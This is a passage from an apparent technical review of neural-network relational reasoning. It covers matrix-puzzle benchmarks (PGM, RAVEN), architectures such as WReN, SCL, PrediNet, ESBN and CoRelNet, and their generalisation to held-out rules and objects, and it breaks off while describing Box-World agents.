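| Held-out triple pairs | Two familiar triples that never occurred together | 63.9 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| Held-out triples | A familiar relation on a familiar attribute, in a new combination | 63.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
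| Held-out line type | Any rule about the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Held-out shape colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Extrapolation | Shades and sizes from the upper half of the scale, after training on the lower half | 69.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

The regimes differ in difficulty, so Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores across rows. The drop from "familiar" to "test" within a row is more informative.

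WReN generalised moderately well to new combinations of rules it had already seen. Of 400 possible pairs of rules (triples), 40 never occurred in training. Accuracy was 22 points lower on puzzles that contained one of these pairs, but still far above chance, so the network had not simply memorised each set of rules as a unit.

It did much worse when the rule was new. In the held-out triples regime, seven of the 29 triples were missing from training. The network might have seen progressions in size and XOR in colour, for example, but never a progression in colour. Accuracy fell by 44 points to 19.0 per cent. Even this may overstate the network's ability, because a test puzzle needed only one new triple and could also contain familiar ones that narrowed down the answer. When training included no rules about the colour of shapes, accuracy was exactly at chance. Barrett and colleagues remark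 that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes.

Extrapolation results are harder to interpret. A network trained only on the lower half of the scale may not represent the upper half accurately, in which case it would fail before comparing anything. Barrett and colleagues suggest this explanation.

Six of the seven regimes (all but extrapolation) test new combinations or values between known ones. All seven stay at the same depth because, even when several triples apply in a puzzle, none takes the result of another as its input. PGM therefore tests something close to substitutivity, but not productivity.

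To produce the last column of the table, Barrett and colleagues had WReN predict a string of 12 binary digits along with its answer. Each digit stands for one of the two objects, five attributes or five relations, and is 1 if any rule in the puzzle involves it. Training minimised

total loss = answer loss + β × explanation loss

with β set to 10, so errors in the explanation counted heavily. This raised accuracy on held-out attribute pairs from 27.2 to 51.7 per cent and on held-out triple pairs from 41.9 to 56.3 per cent. On held-out triples it raised accuracy on familiar puzzles from 63.4 to 80.0 per cent, but the test score hardly moved. The network became much better at the rules it trained on without becoming better at transferring a relation to a new attribute.

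One possible reason is that the string does not encode which relation belongs to which attribute. A puzzle with a progression in the colour of shapes and XOR on the type of lines has the same 12 digits as one with a progression in the type of shapes and XOR on the colour of lines. A network can predict the string by recognising each familiar triple as a whole, without representing "progression" in a form that works for any attribute.

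### The shortcut in RAVEN

In 2019 a different group released RAVEN, a second large set of matrix puzzles. It has 10,000 puzzles for each of seven panel layouts, such as a single central object, two objects side by side or a grid. Its puzzles have more rules than PGM's, with an average of 6.3 each.

RAVEN's wrong answers had a serious flaw. The generator made each one by changing a single attribute of the correct answer, so one can find the correct answer without looking at the puzzle, by picking the most common value of each attribute among the candidates. If the correct answer is a large black triangle, for example, the wrong ones might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most candidates are then large, most are black and most are triangles.

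Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, in *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN*, trained a network on the candidate answers alone, and it scored above 90 per cent. Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, found that CoPINet, then a leading solver, scored 91.4 per cent with the whole puzzle and 95.0 per cent with the context panels blanked out.

Spratley and colleagues fix the flaw by keeping the puzzles but requiring a network to process each candidate separately, as WReN does, so that it cannot find the most common values among the candidates. Sheng Hu and colleagues, who had also discovered the flaw, instead changed how the generator makes wrong answers to produce Balanced-RAVEN. CoPINet's accuracy fell to 46.3 per cent on this dataset.

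WReN could not exploit the shortcut, so its poor results on RAVEN are more trustworthy than the good results of some rivals. They also cast some doubt on whether comparing pairs helps. On Balanced-RAVEN, Wu and colleagues list accuracies of 23.8 per cent for WReN, 40.3 for a ResNet and 44.3 for Wild-ResNet. Wild-ResNet, the control that WReN had beaten by 14.6 points on PGM, beat WReN by 20.5 points on this test.

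Spratley and colleagues report two suspected causes of WReN's weak results on Balanced-RAVEN, the variety of layouts and the shortage of data. Balanced-RAVEN has 42,000 training puzzles, compared with PGM's 1.2 million. But the ResNets had no more data than WReN. WReN's stronger relational bias should have given it an advantage with so few examples, yet it did worse than the ResNets.

### What the encoder contributes

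One reason may be that a comparison can only be as good as the vectors it compares. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) by keeping WReN's relation module and varying the encoder, the part that turns a panel into a vector. They focused on disentangled encoders, which keep each property of the image, such as colour or size, in its own few numbers. Comparing sizes then requires only those few numbers from each panel, whereas if size is spread over the whole vector, the relation module first has to learn to extract it.

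"Are Disentangled Representations Useful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" introduced two new sets of matrix puzzles. In each puzzle, one to three properties stay constant along each row, and the solver picks the missing panel from six candidates. The study trained 360 encoders on single panels without labels, froze them, and then trained ten WReNs on top of each, for 3,600 WReNs in all. Each WReN training step used 32 newly generated puzzles.

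WReNs with more disentangled encoders learned faster and were clearly more accurate up to about 20,000 steps, or 640,000 puzzles. By 100,000 steps, the extra data had mostly made up for less disentanglement, and accuracy depended more on whether the encoder had kept all the information in the image.

In van Steenkiste and colleagues' baseline experiments, a standard WReN, which has to learn its encoder and its comparisons together, performed poorly on average even after 3.2 million puzzles, and some runs got stuck giving every candidate the same probability. With a pre-trained encoder, WReN averaged about 80 per cent on one set of puzzles and 90 per cent on the other. When the researchers gave it the true properties of each panel instead of the image, it did well after only a few steps. The relation module could evidently solve these puzzles, and much of the difficulty was in learning to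 encode the images. However, the puzzles tested only equality, and no rule was missing from training, so the experiment does not explain WReN's failure on new triples.

### Doing better without pairs

Spratley and colleagues removed the pairwise comparison. Their network, Rel-Base, passes each panel through the same CNN, as WReN does. It then stacks the nine vectors in order and slides a small filter along their length, so each step combines a few neighbouring numbers from all nine panels. On neutral PGM puzzles, Rel-Base scored 85.5 per cent, against WReN's 62.6. On extrapolation, WReN's main weakness, Rel-Base also did poorly, scoring 22.05 per cent against WReN's 17.2.

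Some of WReN's lead over Wild-ResNet on PGM may come from encoding each panel before relating it to the others, and not from comparing panels in pairs. Rel-Base also encodes each panel first, and it reached 91.7 per cent on RAVEN. The baseline in Spratley and colleagues' study, a small ResNet, reached 34.5 per cent. Like Wild-ResNet, it scored each candidate separately but mixed raw panels from the start. Encoding each panel first is the main difference between Rel-Base and this baseline.

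The same researchers also built Rel-AIR, which first splits each panel into objects. After training on puzzles with two objects side by side, it scored 66.8 per cent on puzzles with one object above the other, about twice Rel-Base's 32.7 per cent. The test was slightly easier than it seems, because the part that finds objects had already been trained on panels in both layouts, and the researchers chose when to stop training by checking performance on the new layout.

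The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) of Wu and colleagues did better still, with 88.9 per cent on neutral PGM puzzles and 95.0 per cent on Balanced-RAVEN. When its designers blanked out the context panels of the original RAVEN, it dropped to 12.2 per cent, about chance, so it was not using the shortcut. It works in four steps:

1. An object network, which is a CNN, turns each panel into 80 numbers.
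2. An attribute network processes these in ten groups of eight, using the same weights for every group, and returns 80 new numbers.
3. For each of the 80 positions, SCL collects that one number from all nine panels. A relationship network turns these nine numbers into five, again with the same weights for every position.
4. An MLP converts the resulting 400 numbers into a score for the candidate.

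Suppose one of the 80 numbers measures size and another measures shade. If the sizes in the three rows are 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 4, then 3, 4, 5, the relationship network receives those nine numbers. If the shades have the same values, it receives the same input and has to give the same output. So once it has learned to detect a progression in size, it can detect one in shade without further training, as long as the two scales are similar.

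WReN applies the same function g to every pair of panels, but size and shade enter g through different weights, so what g learns about one need not carry over to the other. This plausibly explains WReN's 19.0 per cent on held-out triples. SCL, by contrast, shares its function across attributes. Rel-Base's filter has a similar effect, because it applies the same weights all along the panels' vectors.

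Two further experiments support this account. In one, a version of SCL without shared weights could not learn the task. In the other, Wu and colleagues left one combination of attribute and relation at a time out of Balanced-RAVEN's training puzzles and included it in every test puzzle. Across nine combinations, SCL averaged 90.0 per cent, about 2 points below its accuracy on familiar puzzles, while CoPINet averaged 34.7 per cent. However, the new rule always appeared alongside familiar ones, which could help a solver eliminate candidate answers.

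SCL and Rel-Base still have a relational bias in the broad sense, since they treat panels as entities and force the network to relate them. Their success suggests that summing over pairs is not the best way to relate panels, and that it is important to choose carefully what the shared function applies to.

### Forty rules, five of them held out

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, tested networks on rules they had not seen in training. Each item in their SimplifiedRPM test is a row of three panels that follows exactly one rule. Ten relations (constant, four progressions, addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR) combine with four attributes to make 40 rules. The networks learned to identify a row's rule by training on 10,000 rows for each of 35 rules, with the other five held out.

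The test used only those five. A network received a sample row and two others, one of which followed the same rule as the sample. Shang and colleagues took the network's internal vector for each row and counted the trial as correct if the matching row's vector was closer to the sample's than the other row's was. Random guessing would succeed half the time. They repeated the whole procedure with 15 different choices of held-out rules.

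All four networks tested did better than guessing. SCL made the fewest errors, followed by a vision transformer, which cuts each panel into nine patches and applies four layers of self-attention to them. WReN and ResNet-50 had similarly high error rates, so summing over pairs of panels gave little or no advantage over an ordinary deep CNN when the test rules were entirely new. The transformer's better result suggests that relating entities was still useful, but the transformer differs from WReN in too many ways to show which feature helped.

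Shang and colleagues also measured how well the vectors of different rules separated at each layer. One of their measures, which they call the signal, is

signal = ‖cₐ − c_b‖² / Rₐ²

where cₐ and c_b are the average vectors for rules a and b, and Rₐ² measures how widely the vectors for rule a spread around their average. A larger signal means that the two rules are farther apart relative to this spread. The full measure also takes account of the number of directions in which the vectors vary, among other things, and it predicted the networks' error rates closely. In WReN it stopped improving at the layer that sums over pairs, and the MLP after the sum added nothing. In SCL it rose sharply in the first layer of the final MLP.

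WReN did worst on arithmetic rules, in which the third panel's value is the sum or difference of the first two. These rules involve all three panels, as exclusive-or does, but the pairwise design doesn't seem to explain the result, because the transformer also did worst on arithmetic and ResNet-50 did worse on it than on logical rules. All three models had learned the arithmetic rules more accurately than the logical ones in training, so the difficulty was in transferring them to new attributes.

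The researchers gave 130 of the trials to 25 people. The people were wrong 27.0 per cent of the time and SCL 26.8 per cent, and both tended to make more errors on the same rules (a rank correlation of 0.62). For WReN the correlation was −0.67, so it tended to fail where people succeeded. People have a lifetime of experience with such patterns, however, so the similar error rates do not mean that SCL learns rules as people do.

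### Specialised solvers in 2026

The best specialised networks now score almost perfectly on PGM puzzles like those in training. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) reports that these networks still fall to near chance on extrapolation and on held-out attributes, the regimes where WReN failed in 2018.

Much recent work uses a network with two parts. The first finds the objects, often by slot attention, in which a fixed number of vectors called slots compete for regions of the image until each represents one object. The second relates the objects. In SLOT-DWN, a network that Eren and colleagues propose, the second part consists entirely of look-up tables on binary digits.

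SLOT-DWN first discards empty slots and sorts the rest by position. It then turns each number in a slot into 1s and 0s by comparing it with several thresholds. With thresholds at 1, 2 and 3, for instance, the number 2.5 becomes 1, 1, 0. Similar numbers get similar codes, which makes training easier.

Next, the network compares every pair of objects digit by digit. A table with four entries takes one digit from the first object and the corresponding digit from the second. If training sets the entries for (0, 0) and (1, 1) to 1 and the other two to 0, the table outputs 1 only when the digits agree. The network uses the same set of tables for every pair, much as a Relation Network reuses g, but each table can use only two corresponding digits. Further tables combine the results, and a candidate's score is the number of ones in the final output.

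Eren and colleagues tested SLOT-DWN on matrix puzzles with one object per panel, not on the harder PGM or RAVEN. They tested their networks on both familiar shapes and shapes absent from training. The strongest competing model, Slot-Abstractor, relates slots through attention. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rules per puzzle | SLOT-DWN, familiar shapes | SLOT-DWN, new shapes | Slot-Abstractor, familiar shapes | Slot-Abstractor, new shapes |
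|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94.4 | 83.8 | 99.5 | 92.3 |
| Two | 84.7 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 80.0 |
| Three | 80.3 | 70.4 | 88.3 | 78.3 |

The logic network was less accurate throughout, but its reasoning stage needed only about 0.7 million arithmetic operations per puzzle, compared with 274 million for Slot-Abstractor. This makes little practical difference, because both networks first use about 13.6 billion operations to find the objects.

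On a simpler task, the same study compared SLOT-DWN with a Relation Network that received its objects from slot attention. Both trained on only five of 100 objects and then had to judge whether two unseen objects were the same. The Relation Network was right 77.3 per cent of the time and SLOT-DWN 98.6 per cent. In a harder version, the networks had to choose the pair of objects whose relation, same or different, matched that of a given pair. The Relation Network scored 61.6 per cent on this version and SLOT-DWN 88.5 per cent.

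Eren and colleagues then removed parts of SLOT-DWN to see which mattered in this harder version. Accuracy fell from 88.5 to 73.3 per cent without the shared tables that compare objects, and to 57.4 per cent with an ordinary encoder in place of the one that finds objects.

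## Do learned relations carry over to unfamiliar objects?

A Relation Network can learn to judge whether two objects are the same but still fail when an object combines a colour and a shape it has only seen separately. Kim, Ricci and Serre showed this in *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018) with a variant of Sort-of-CLEVR. The original dataset has only 12 possible objects (six colours and two shapes), few enough for a network to memorise, and its questions never ask whether two objects match in both colour and shape.

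Kim and colleagues made 12 versions of the dataset, each missing one of the 12 objects. Every image showed two objects, identical in half the images, and the network had to answer "same" or "different". The version without cyan squares, for example, still contained cyan circles and green squares. The test images included the missing object. Averaged over the 12 versions, training accuracy passed 80 per cent within 50,000 examples and rose to about 90 per cent, but accuracy on the missing object stayed at chance.

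Sharing g across all pairs does not prevent this failure, because g can still consist of a separate check for each familiar object, like the hand-made g that failed on purple. With 11 objects in training, 11 such checks fit the data perfectly, so training did little to favour a more general rule.

A second experiment used far more varied objects, drawn at random from the 65,536 possible 4 by 4 patterns of black and white squares. Kim and colleagues placed two of these patterns at random positions in images of increasing size and trained the network ten times for each size, on 20 million images each time. As the images grew, fewer runs learned the task, and at 180 by 180 pixels none did. An ordinary CNN had much the same difficulty.

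Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, suggest that a CNN solves same-different tasks with "subtraction templates". A template is a filter with a positive region and a negative one, so two identical patterns cancel out if one falls in each region. Each template works for any pattern, but only for one relative position of the two patterns. Larger images allow more relative positions and so require more templates. A Relation Network should avoid this problem, but its cells cover large, overlapping patches of the image, which may contain part of a pattern or both patterns.

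To test whether separating the objects would help, Kim and colleagues split each image into two, with one object in each, and gave the two images to identical copies of a CNN. This network learned the task within 5 million images at every size. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in separating the objects, which this network did not have to do.

### The Relations Game

Shanahan and colleagues designed the Relations Game to test PrediNet on objects that share neither shape nor colour with those in training. Each image shows objects on a 3 by 3 grid. The training objects are pentominoes, made of five squares. One test set uses hexominoes, made of six squares, and the other uses striped squares.

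The five single tasks are:

- *same*: two objects match in shape, colour and orientation.
- *between*: three objects lie in a line and the outer two match.
- *occurs*: the object in the top row also appears among the three in the bottom row.
- *xoccurs*: as in "occurs", but the other two objects in the bottom row must also differ from each other.
- *colour/shape*: two objects share a colour, a shape, both or neither.

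The negative examples include many near misses, such as two objects with the same colour but different shapes. All five networks had the same CNN and small output MLP, and differed only in the module between them. The table gives their percentage accuracy on hexominoes after 100,000 batches of ten images. Chance is 25 per cent for colour/shape and 50 per cent for the rest.

| Task | One-layer MLP | Two-layer MLP | Relation Network | Self-attention | PrediNet |
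|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 96.1 | 96.4 | 73.2 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Between | 98.7 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| Occurs | 88.0 | 94.8 | 61.6 | 88.4 | 98.5 |
| Xoccurs | 81.5 | 84.4 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 95.4 |
| Colour/shape | 66.1 | 66.9 | 43.9 | 96.9 | 97.8 |

PrediNet was the most accurate model on every task, and it was almost as accurate on striped squares. Its lead over the MLPs was small on "same" and "between" but reached 11 points on "xoccurs", which requires several comparisons at once.

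The Relation Network came last on four of the five tasks and next to last on "xoccurs", where it and self-attention were both close to chance. On "same", it scored 23 points lower than an MLP with no relational bias. The form of a relational bias therefore matters as well as its presence. PrediNet and the Relation Network both compare pairs of entities, but differences in how they compare them and combine the results accounted for a 27-point gap on the simplest task.

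### Why did an MLP beat a Relation Network?

Some of the Relation Network's weakness may come from Shanahan and colleagues' decision to average the outputs of g, where the original design adds them. A 5 by 5 feature map gives 625 ordered pairs, so the average is the sum divided by 625. The network can still represent the same functions, but each pair has a much smaller effect on the output, so training may adjust g very slowly.

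The main experiments also used plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Adam, a common alternative, adapts the step size for each weight, which should compensate for much of the averaging. But Shanahan and colleagues repeated the experiments with Adam and got qualitatively similar results, so slow training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

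In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, Kerg and colleagues (2022) report that a Relation Network did much better on the same task, scoring 92.9 per cent on hexominoes. They gave the network the nine squares of the grid one at a time, so each entity was one whole object or a blank. They also used context normalisation, which re-centres and rescales the numbers in each object's vector relative to the other objects in the same problem. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that separating the objects makes comparison much easier. But part of the Relation Network's weakness remained, since it scored only 73.6 per cent on "between", compared with 94.9 per cent for an LSTM.

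The subtraction templates also help explain the MLPs' good results. Nine grid squares make only 36 pairs of positions, and an MLP could learn a template for each. Because a template works for any pattern, the MLP would have little difficulty with hexominoes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) provides related evidence. It describes ordinary networks that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, and could do so for new objects when the inputs had distributed representations, in which many numbers together describe each object. Generalising "same" to new objects therefore does not always require a relational architecture.

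### Reusing a relation with frozen weights

Shanahan and colleagues also tested whether what a network learned on one task was useful for another. Their protocol has four stages:

1. A network learns the target task from scratch, for comparison.
2. A new network learns a different task or set of tasks, called the curriculum.
3. The researchers freeze its CNN and central module, give its output MLP new random weights and train only that MLP on the target task.
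4. As a control, they reuse only the pre-trained CNN.

Stage 3 matters most because the output MLP has just eight hidden units, so it can learn the target only if the frozen module already supplies the right comparisons. All accuracies are for striped squares.

In one experiment, the curriculum consisted of all five column patterns, such as ABA, in which the top and bottom objects match. The target was the same five patterns in rows. PrediNet reached 85 per cent, while the other four networks stayed at chance. In another experiment, the curriculum was "between" alone and the targets were three column patterns. PrediNet learned fastest and was the only network to reach 90 per cent. The control in stage 4 showed that the pre-trained CNN could not account for this on its own.

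PrediNet can probably use a comparison learned on columns for rows too, because it applies the same learned scales to whichever objects its heads select, and most of its heads did not consistently attend to fixed places in the image. An MLP trained on columns gets no training signal for comparing objects side by side, and it cannot learn to do so once its weights are frozen.

In the "match rows" task, a network judges whether two rows follow the same pattern. PrediNet's advantage was greatest when this task required comparisons in new places. After a curriculum of three row patterns, PrediNet did better than only two of the four other networks. After a curriculum of the corresponding column patterns, it did about as well as before, while the others fell to chance.

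The benefit was smaller on tasks without new objects. Shanahan and colleagues replaced a large fully connected layer with PrediNet in an agent that played 57 Atari games. The modified agent's scores were similar to the original's on 53 games, worse on three and better on one, although it had about 1.6 million weights and the original had 5.1 million.

### Keeping relations apart from objects

A network cannot memorise features that never reach its decision-making part. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, proposed, is built on this principle. It has two streams. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a controller, which is an LSTM, produces the answer without ever receiving these vectors. A memory links the two:

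1. When an image arrives, the network stores its vector in the memory next to a label that the controller has produced.
2. It compares the next image's vector with all the stored ones by a dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the controller receives the weighted mixture of its own earlier labels, with a number that measures how close the matches were.

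Suppose the images are a dog, a cat and the same dog. The controller might label the first two "one" and "two". When the dog reappears, it matches the first stored vector, so the controller gets "one" back. A plane, a car and the same plane would give the controller the same information. The controller needs the closeness number when only one image is in memory, because the softmax then gives that image a weight of 1 whether it matches or not. Without this number, ESBN scored 50 per cent at judging "same" or "different".

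Webb and colleagues tested ESBN on 100 written characters. In the hardest version of the same/different task, the networks trained on four problems made from two characters and were tested on the other 98. For the three other tasks, the researchers held out 95 characters from training. In *matching pairs*, the network picks which of two pairs shows the same relation as a given pair. In *set of three*, it completes a row so that it contains the same three characters as the row above, in any order. In *row pattern*, it completes a row to match the pattern of the row above, such as ABA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

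| Network | Same/different | Matching pairs | Set of three | Row pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Self-attention (Transformer) | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Relation Network | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| PrediNet | 61.6 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 59.9 |
| LSTM | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

PrediNet performed strongly in the Relations Game, where it was trained on 25 colours and 37 shapes, but it was no better than an LSTM on the last two tasks, where it was trained on only five characters.

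The Relation Network scored only 35.6 and 41.5 per cent on the last two tasks, even with no characters held out. Webb and colleagues suspect this is because the rules involve three objects and the network compares two at a time. With ten times as many training problems, it reached 84.5 and 89.2 per cent, so the pairwise design made these rules harder to learn but not impossible.

All the results in the table depend on context normalisation. When 85 characters were held out of the same/different task, the Relation Network scored 100 per cent with normalisation and 53.2 without it. Without normalisation, ESBN also stayed at chance on same/different, and it fell to chance on matching pairs when 95 characters were held out. It still reached 95.2 per cent on row patterns, where no other network exceeded 39 without normalisation. Separating the streams clearly helps, but it was not enough by itself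 for all four tasks.

Memory alone does not explain ESBN's success. The Neural Turing Machine also has an external memory, but it feeds the image vectors directly to its controller, and it scored 53.3 per cent on the hardest same/different test. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) reports the same contrast on another task and attributes it to separating the two streams.

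### The relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, gave this principle a name. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to the later stages of reasoning. For objects x₁ to x_N, the later stages receive

R = { r(xᵢ, xⱼ) : i ≠ j }

and nothing else, where r is a function that compares two objects. If R is enough to determine the answer, the bottleneck removes only information that the network does not need and might otherwise memorise.

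The Relation Network has no such bottleneck, because its g can pass on "there is a cyan circle" along with, or instead of, "these two match". In their review, Webb and colleagues say this is why the network is prone to shortcuts that fit only the training objects. PrediNet is more constrained, because it passes on only differences and the objects' positions.

CoRelNet, designed by Kerg and colleagues, is the simplest form of the idea. It calculates the dot product of every pair of object vectors, applies a softmax to each row of the resulting table and passes the table to an MLP. For an ABA pattern, the dot products form the same kind of table as the earlier scene with red, blue and red objects. The Relation Network adds up the entries, but CoRelNet's MLP receives each one separately, so it can tell which objects match.

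Because CoRelNet has so few parts, Kerg and colleagues could change them one at a time to find out which mattered on the four character tasks:

- **The bottleneck.** When they also gave the object vectors to the final stage, accuracy on new objects fell. The extra information gave the network something to memorise.
- **The comparison.** They replaced the dot product z₁·z₂ with (W₁z₁)·(W₂z₂), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. This can represent the original comparison if the two matrices are equal, but training did not find that solution and accuracy on new objects fell.
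- **The encoder.** An encoder with random weights, never trained, worked about as well as a trained one.
- **The final stage.** A plain MLP did at least as well as ESBN's recurrent controller.

The most important factor was using a fixed comparison that works for any object and passing on only its results. The dot product is guaranteed to score identical objects higher than different ones only when their vectors have equal length, although Kerg and colleagues say it always does. In the earlier colour example, purple (0.5, 0, 0.5) scores 0.5 with both itself and red (1, 0, 0). This may partly explain why rescaling the vectors has such a large effect.

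### What the bottleneck leaves out

Kerg and colleagues also ran CoRelNet on the Relations Game, with the grid squares presented one at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy on hexominoes. "Match rows" is a single task here, without a curriculum.

| Task | CoRelNet | ESBN | PrediNet | Transformer | LSTM | Relation Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 94.7 | 60.9 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 92.9 |
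| Between | 96.6 | 79.5 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 94.9 | 73.6 |
| Occurs | 96.2 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 95.9 | 92.2 | 71.2 |
| Xoccurs | 92.2 | 63.0 | 67.2 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 65.7 |
| Match rows | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Colour/shape | 47.2 | 31.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 80.1 | 77.5 |

CoRelNet did best on the tasks that combine several comparisons, and only CoRelNet and ESBN learned to match rows at all. PrediNet scored 28 points lower on "xoccurs" than in the original experiments. These scores are not directly comparable, because the input was different and training lasted 2,500 steps rather than 100,000 batches.

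CoRelNet's weakness is the colour/shape task. It has only one similarity score per pair, which is a poor way to record that two objects share a colour but not a shape. PrediNet's 16 scales can record colour and shape separately. A bottleneck makes a comparison transferable, but the network still has to learn which properties to compare. When Kerg and colleagues added background colours that the network was supposed to ignore, the random encoder failed, and even trained encoders often needed a strong penalty during training.

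Later designs loosen the restriction to a single score. The Abstractor, which the 2023 review describes, uses multiple attention heads to capture several relations at once. It calculates attention weights from the objects, as self-attention does, but uses them to mix learned symbols that contain no object features. Slot-Abstractor stacks such layers on top of slot attention. Eren and colleagues argue that this kind of attention only approximates exact relations such as equality. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025) adds that relational bottlenecks may not work well for more complex relations.

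### Changing the training instead

An ordinary CNN can also learn a version of "same" that carries over to new kinds of shape, if the training procedure rewards this. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) used ten same/different tasks, each with its own kind of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. CNNs trained conventionally on all ten tasks averaged about chance, even on new images of the same kinds of shape.

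The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn each task quickly. Conventional training minimises the total error Σ Lₜ(φ) of one set of weights φ over all tasks t. Meta-learning minimises

Σ Lₜ( θ − α∇Lₜ(θ) )

which is the total error after the starting weights θ have taken one step of size α towards solving each task. Weights that merely record the details of one kind of shape do badly by this measure, because they have to be a good starting point for all the others.

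Gupta and colleagues left out one kind of shape at a time. A CNN with six convolutional layers reached about 95 per cent or more on seven of the ten omitted kinds, and did less well on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Each test is easier than the Relations Game because the network first adapts to four to ten labelled examples, whereas the Relations Game gives no examples of the new objects. But the architecture and images were the same as before, so the improvement came from the training method alone.

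### New objects, but no longer chains

These results rule out the stronger reading of Klinger and colleagues' suspicion, that a relational bias brings no benefit without a compositional mechanism. ESBN is weaker evidence against it, because its recurrent controller might count as such a mechanism. But PrediNet and CoRelNet have no repeated step, and both beat ordinary networks on unfamiliar objects, PrediNet by 11 points on "xoccurs" and CoRelNet by even more on matching rows. A relational bias alone can therefore produce substitutivity. The Relation Network's results show that not every relational bias does, and ordinary networks sometimes achieve it too.

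None of these tests measures productivity. "Xoccurs" requires more comparisons than "same", and matching rows requires comparing relations with one another, but each task takes the same number of steps in testing as in training. Kerg and colleagues came closest to testing new structures by training networks on some patterns of matching objects, such as ABA, and testing them on others, such as ABC. CoRelNet was almost perfect on two such tasks, but the test patterns weren't longer than the training patterns.

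CoRelNet could not accept a longer problem without changes. Its MLP has a separate weight for every entry in the table of similarities, so a network built for nine objects takes exactly 81 numbers, and a tenth object would make 100. ESBN can process a sequence of any length. In a counting experiment that the 2023 review describes, it learned the numbers up to five gradually and then learned higher ones quickly. However, it trained on those higher numbers too, so the experiment measured how fast it learned them, not whether it could count beyond its training.

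## Why do relational agents solve longer Box-World puzzles than they trained on?

Zambaldi and colleagues trained an agent with self-attention on Box-World levels with at most four locked boxes on the way to the gem. Without further training, it solved more than 88 per cent of levels with six, eight or ten boxes. This is productivity, but much of the repetition that a longer chain requires comes from the game, because the agent can work through the chain one lock at a time and see the result of each move before it chooses the next.

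### The rules of Box-World

A level is a room of 12 by 12 pixels. The agent is a dark grey pixel that can move up, down, left or right. A coloured pixel on its own is a loose key, and the agent picks it up by walking over it. Two coloured pixels side by side are a box. The right pixel is the lock and the left one shows the contents, usually another key. If the agent holds a key of the lock's colour, it can walk over the lock, which then disappears and frees the contents. Each key works only once, and a pixel in the top left corner shows which key the agent holds. One box contains the gem, a white pixel.

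The agent earns 1 point for each box it opens on the path to the gem and 10 points for the gem itself. If it opens a distractor box, which belongs to a branch that ends with a useless key, it loses 1 point and the level ends immediately.

The game generates each level as a random tree of boxes in up to 20 colours, then scatters the boxes around the room. The solution length, the number of distractor branches and the length of those branches control the difficulty. The solution length is the number of locked boxes on the path from the loose key to the gem, including the gem's own box (*Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, 2019).

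The tree can branch in two ways. With forward branching, one key may fit several locks, only one of which is on the path to the gem, so the agent has to work out where each box leads before it uses the key. With backward branching, each key fits only one lock, although several boxes may contain keys of the same colour. The agent can open whichever lock matches the key it holds, without planning further.

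### The agent and its control

Zambaldi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and receives no examples of correct moves. At every step, their network processes the current image in four stages:

1. Two small convolutional layers turn the image into a feature map, and the network tags each cell with its coordinates. Each cell summarises a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so one entity can include both the lock and the contents of a box.
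2. One or more blocks of self-attention update the entities. All the blocks share the same weights.
3. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature across all the cells.
4. An MLP turns these values into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the reward still to come.

This is an actor-critic method, in which the move probabilities are the actor and the estimate is the critic. Training changes the actor's weights in the direction

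(R − V(s)) ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of move a in situation s, V(s) is the critic's estimate and R is the reward that followed, with later rewards counting for less. If a move turned out better than the critic estimated, R − V(s) is positive and the move becomes more likely. A hundred copies of the agent played at the same time and sent their experience to a single learner.

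The control agent was the same except that it had three to six residual convolutional blocks instead of self-attention. Each block had two layers with 3 by 3 kernels, so the largest control had 12 of these layers. That was enough in principle to carry information across the whole room, but each layer could pass it only between neighbouring positions.

Zambaldi and colleagues plotted the attention weights for objects on the solution path to see what the attention had learned. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent, which may have helped with navigation. A key and its lock have the same colour, so the first head might only have been matching identical pixel values. To check, they repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes, so that nothing in the input showed which key belonged to which lock. Keys still attended to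 the locks they could open, and locks to their keys.

### Longer solutions and new combinations

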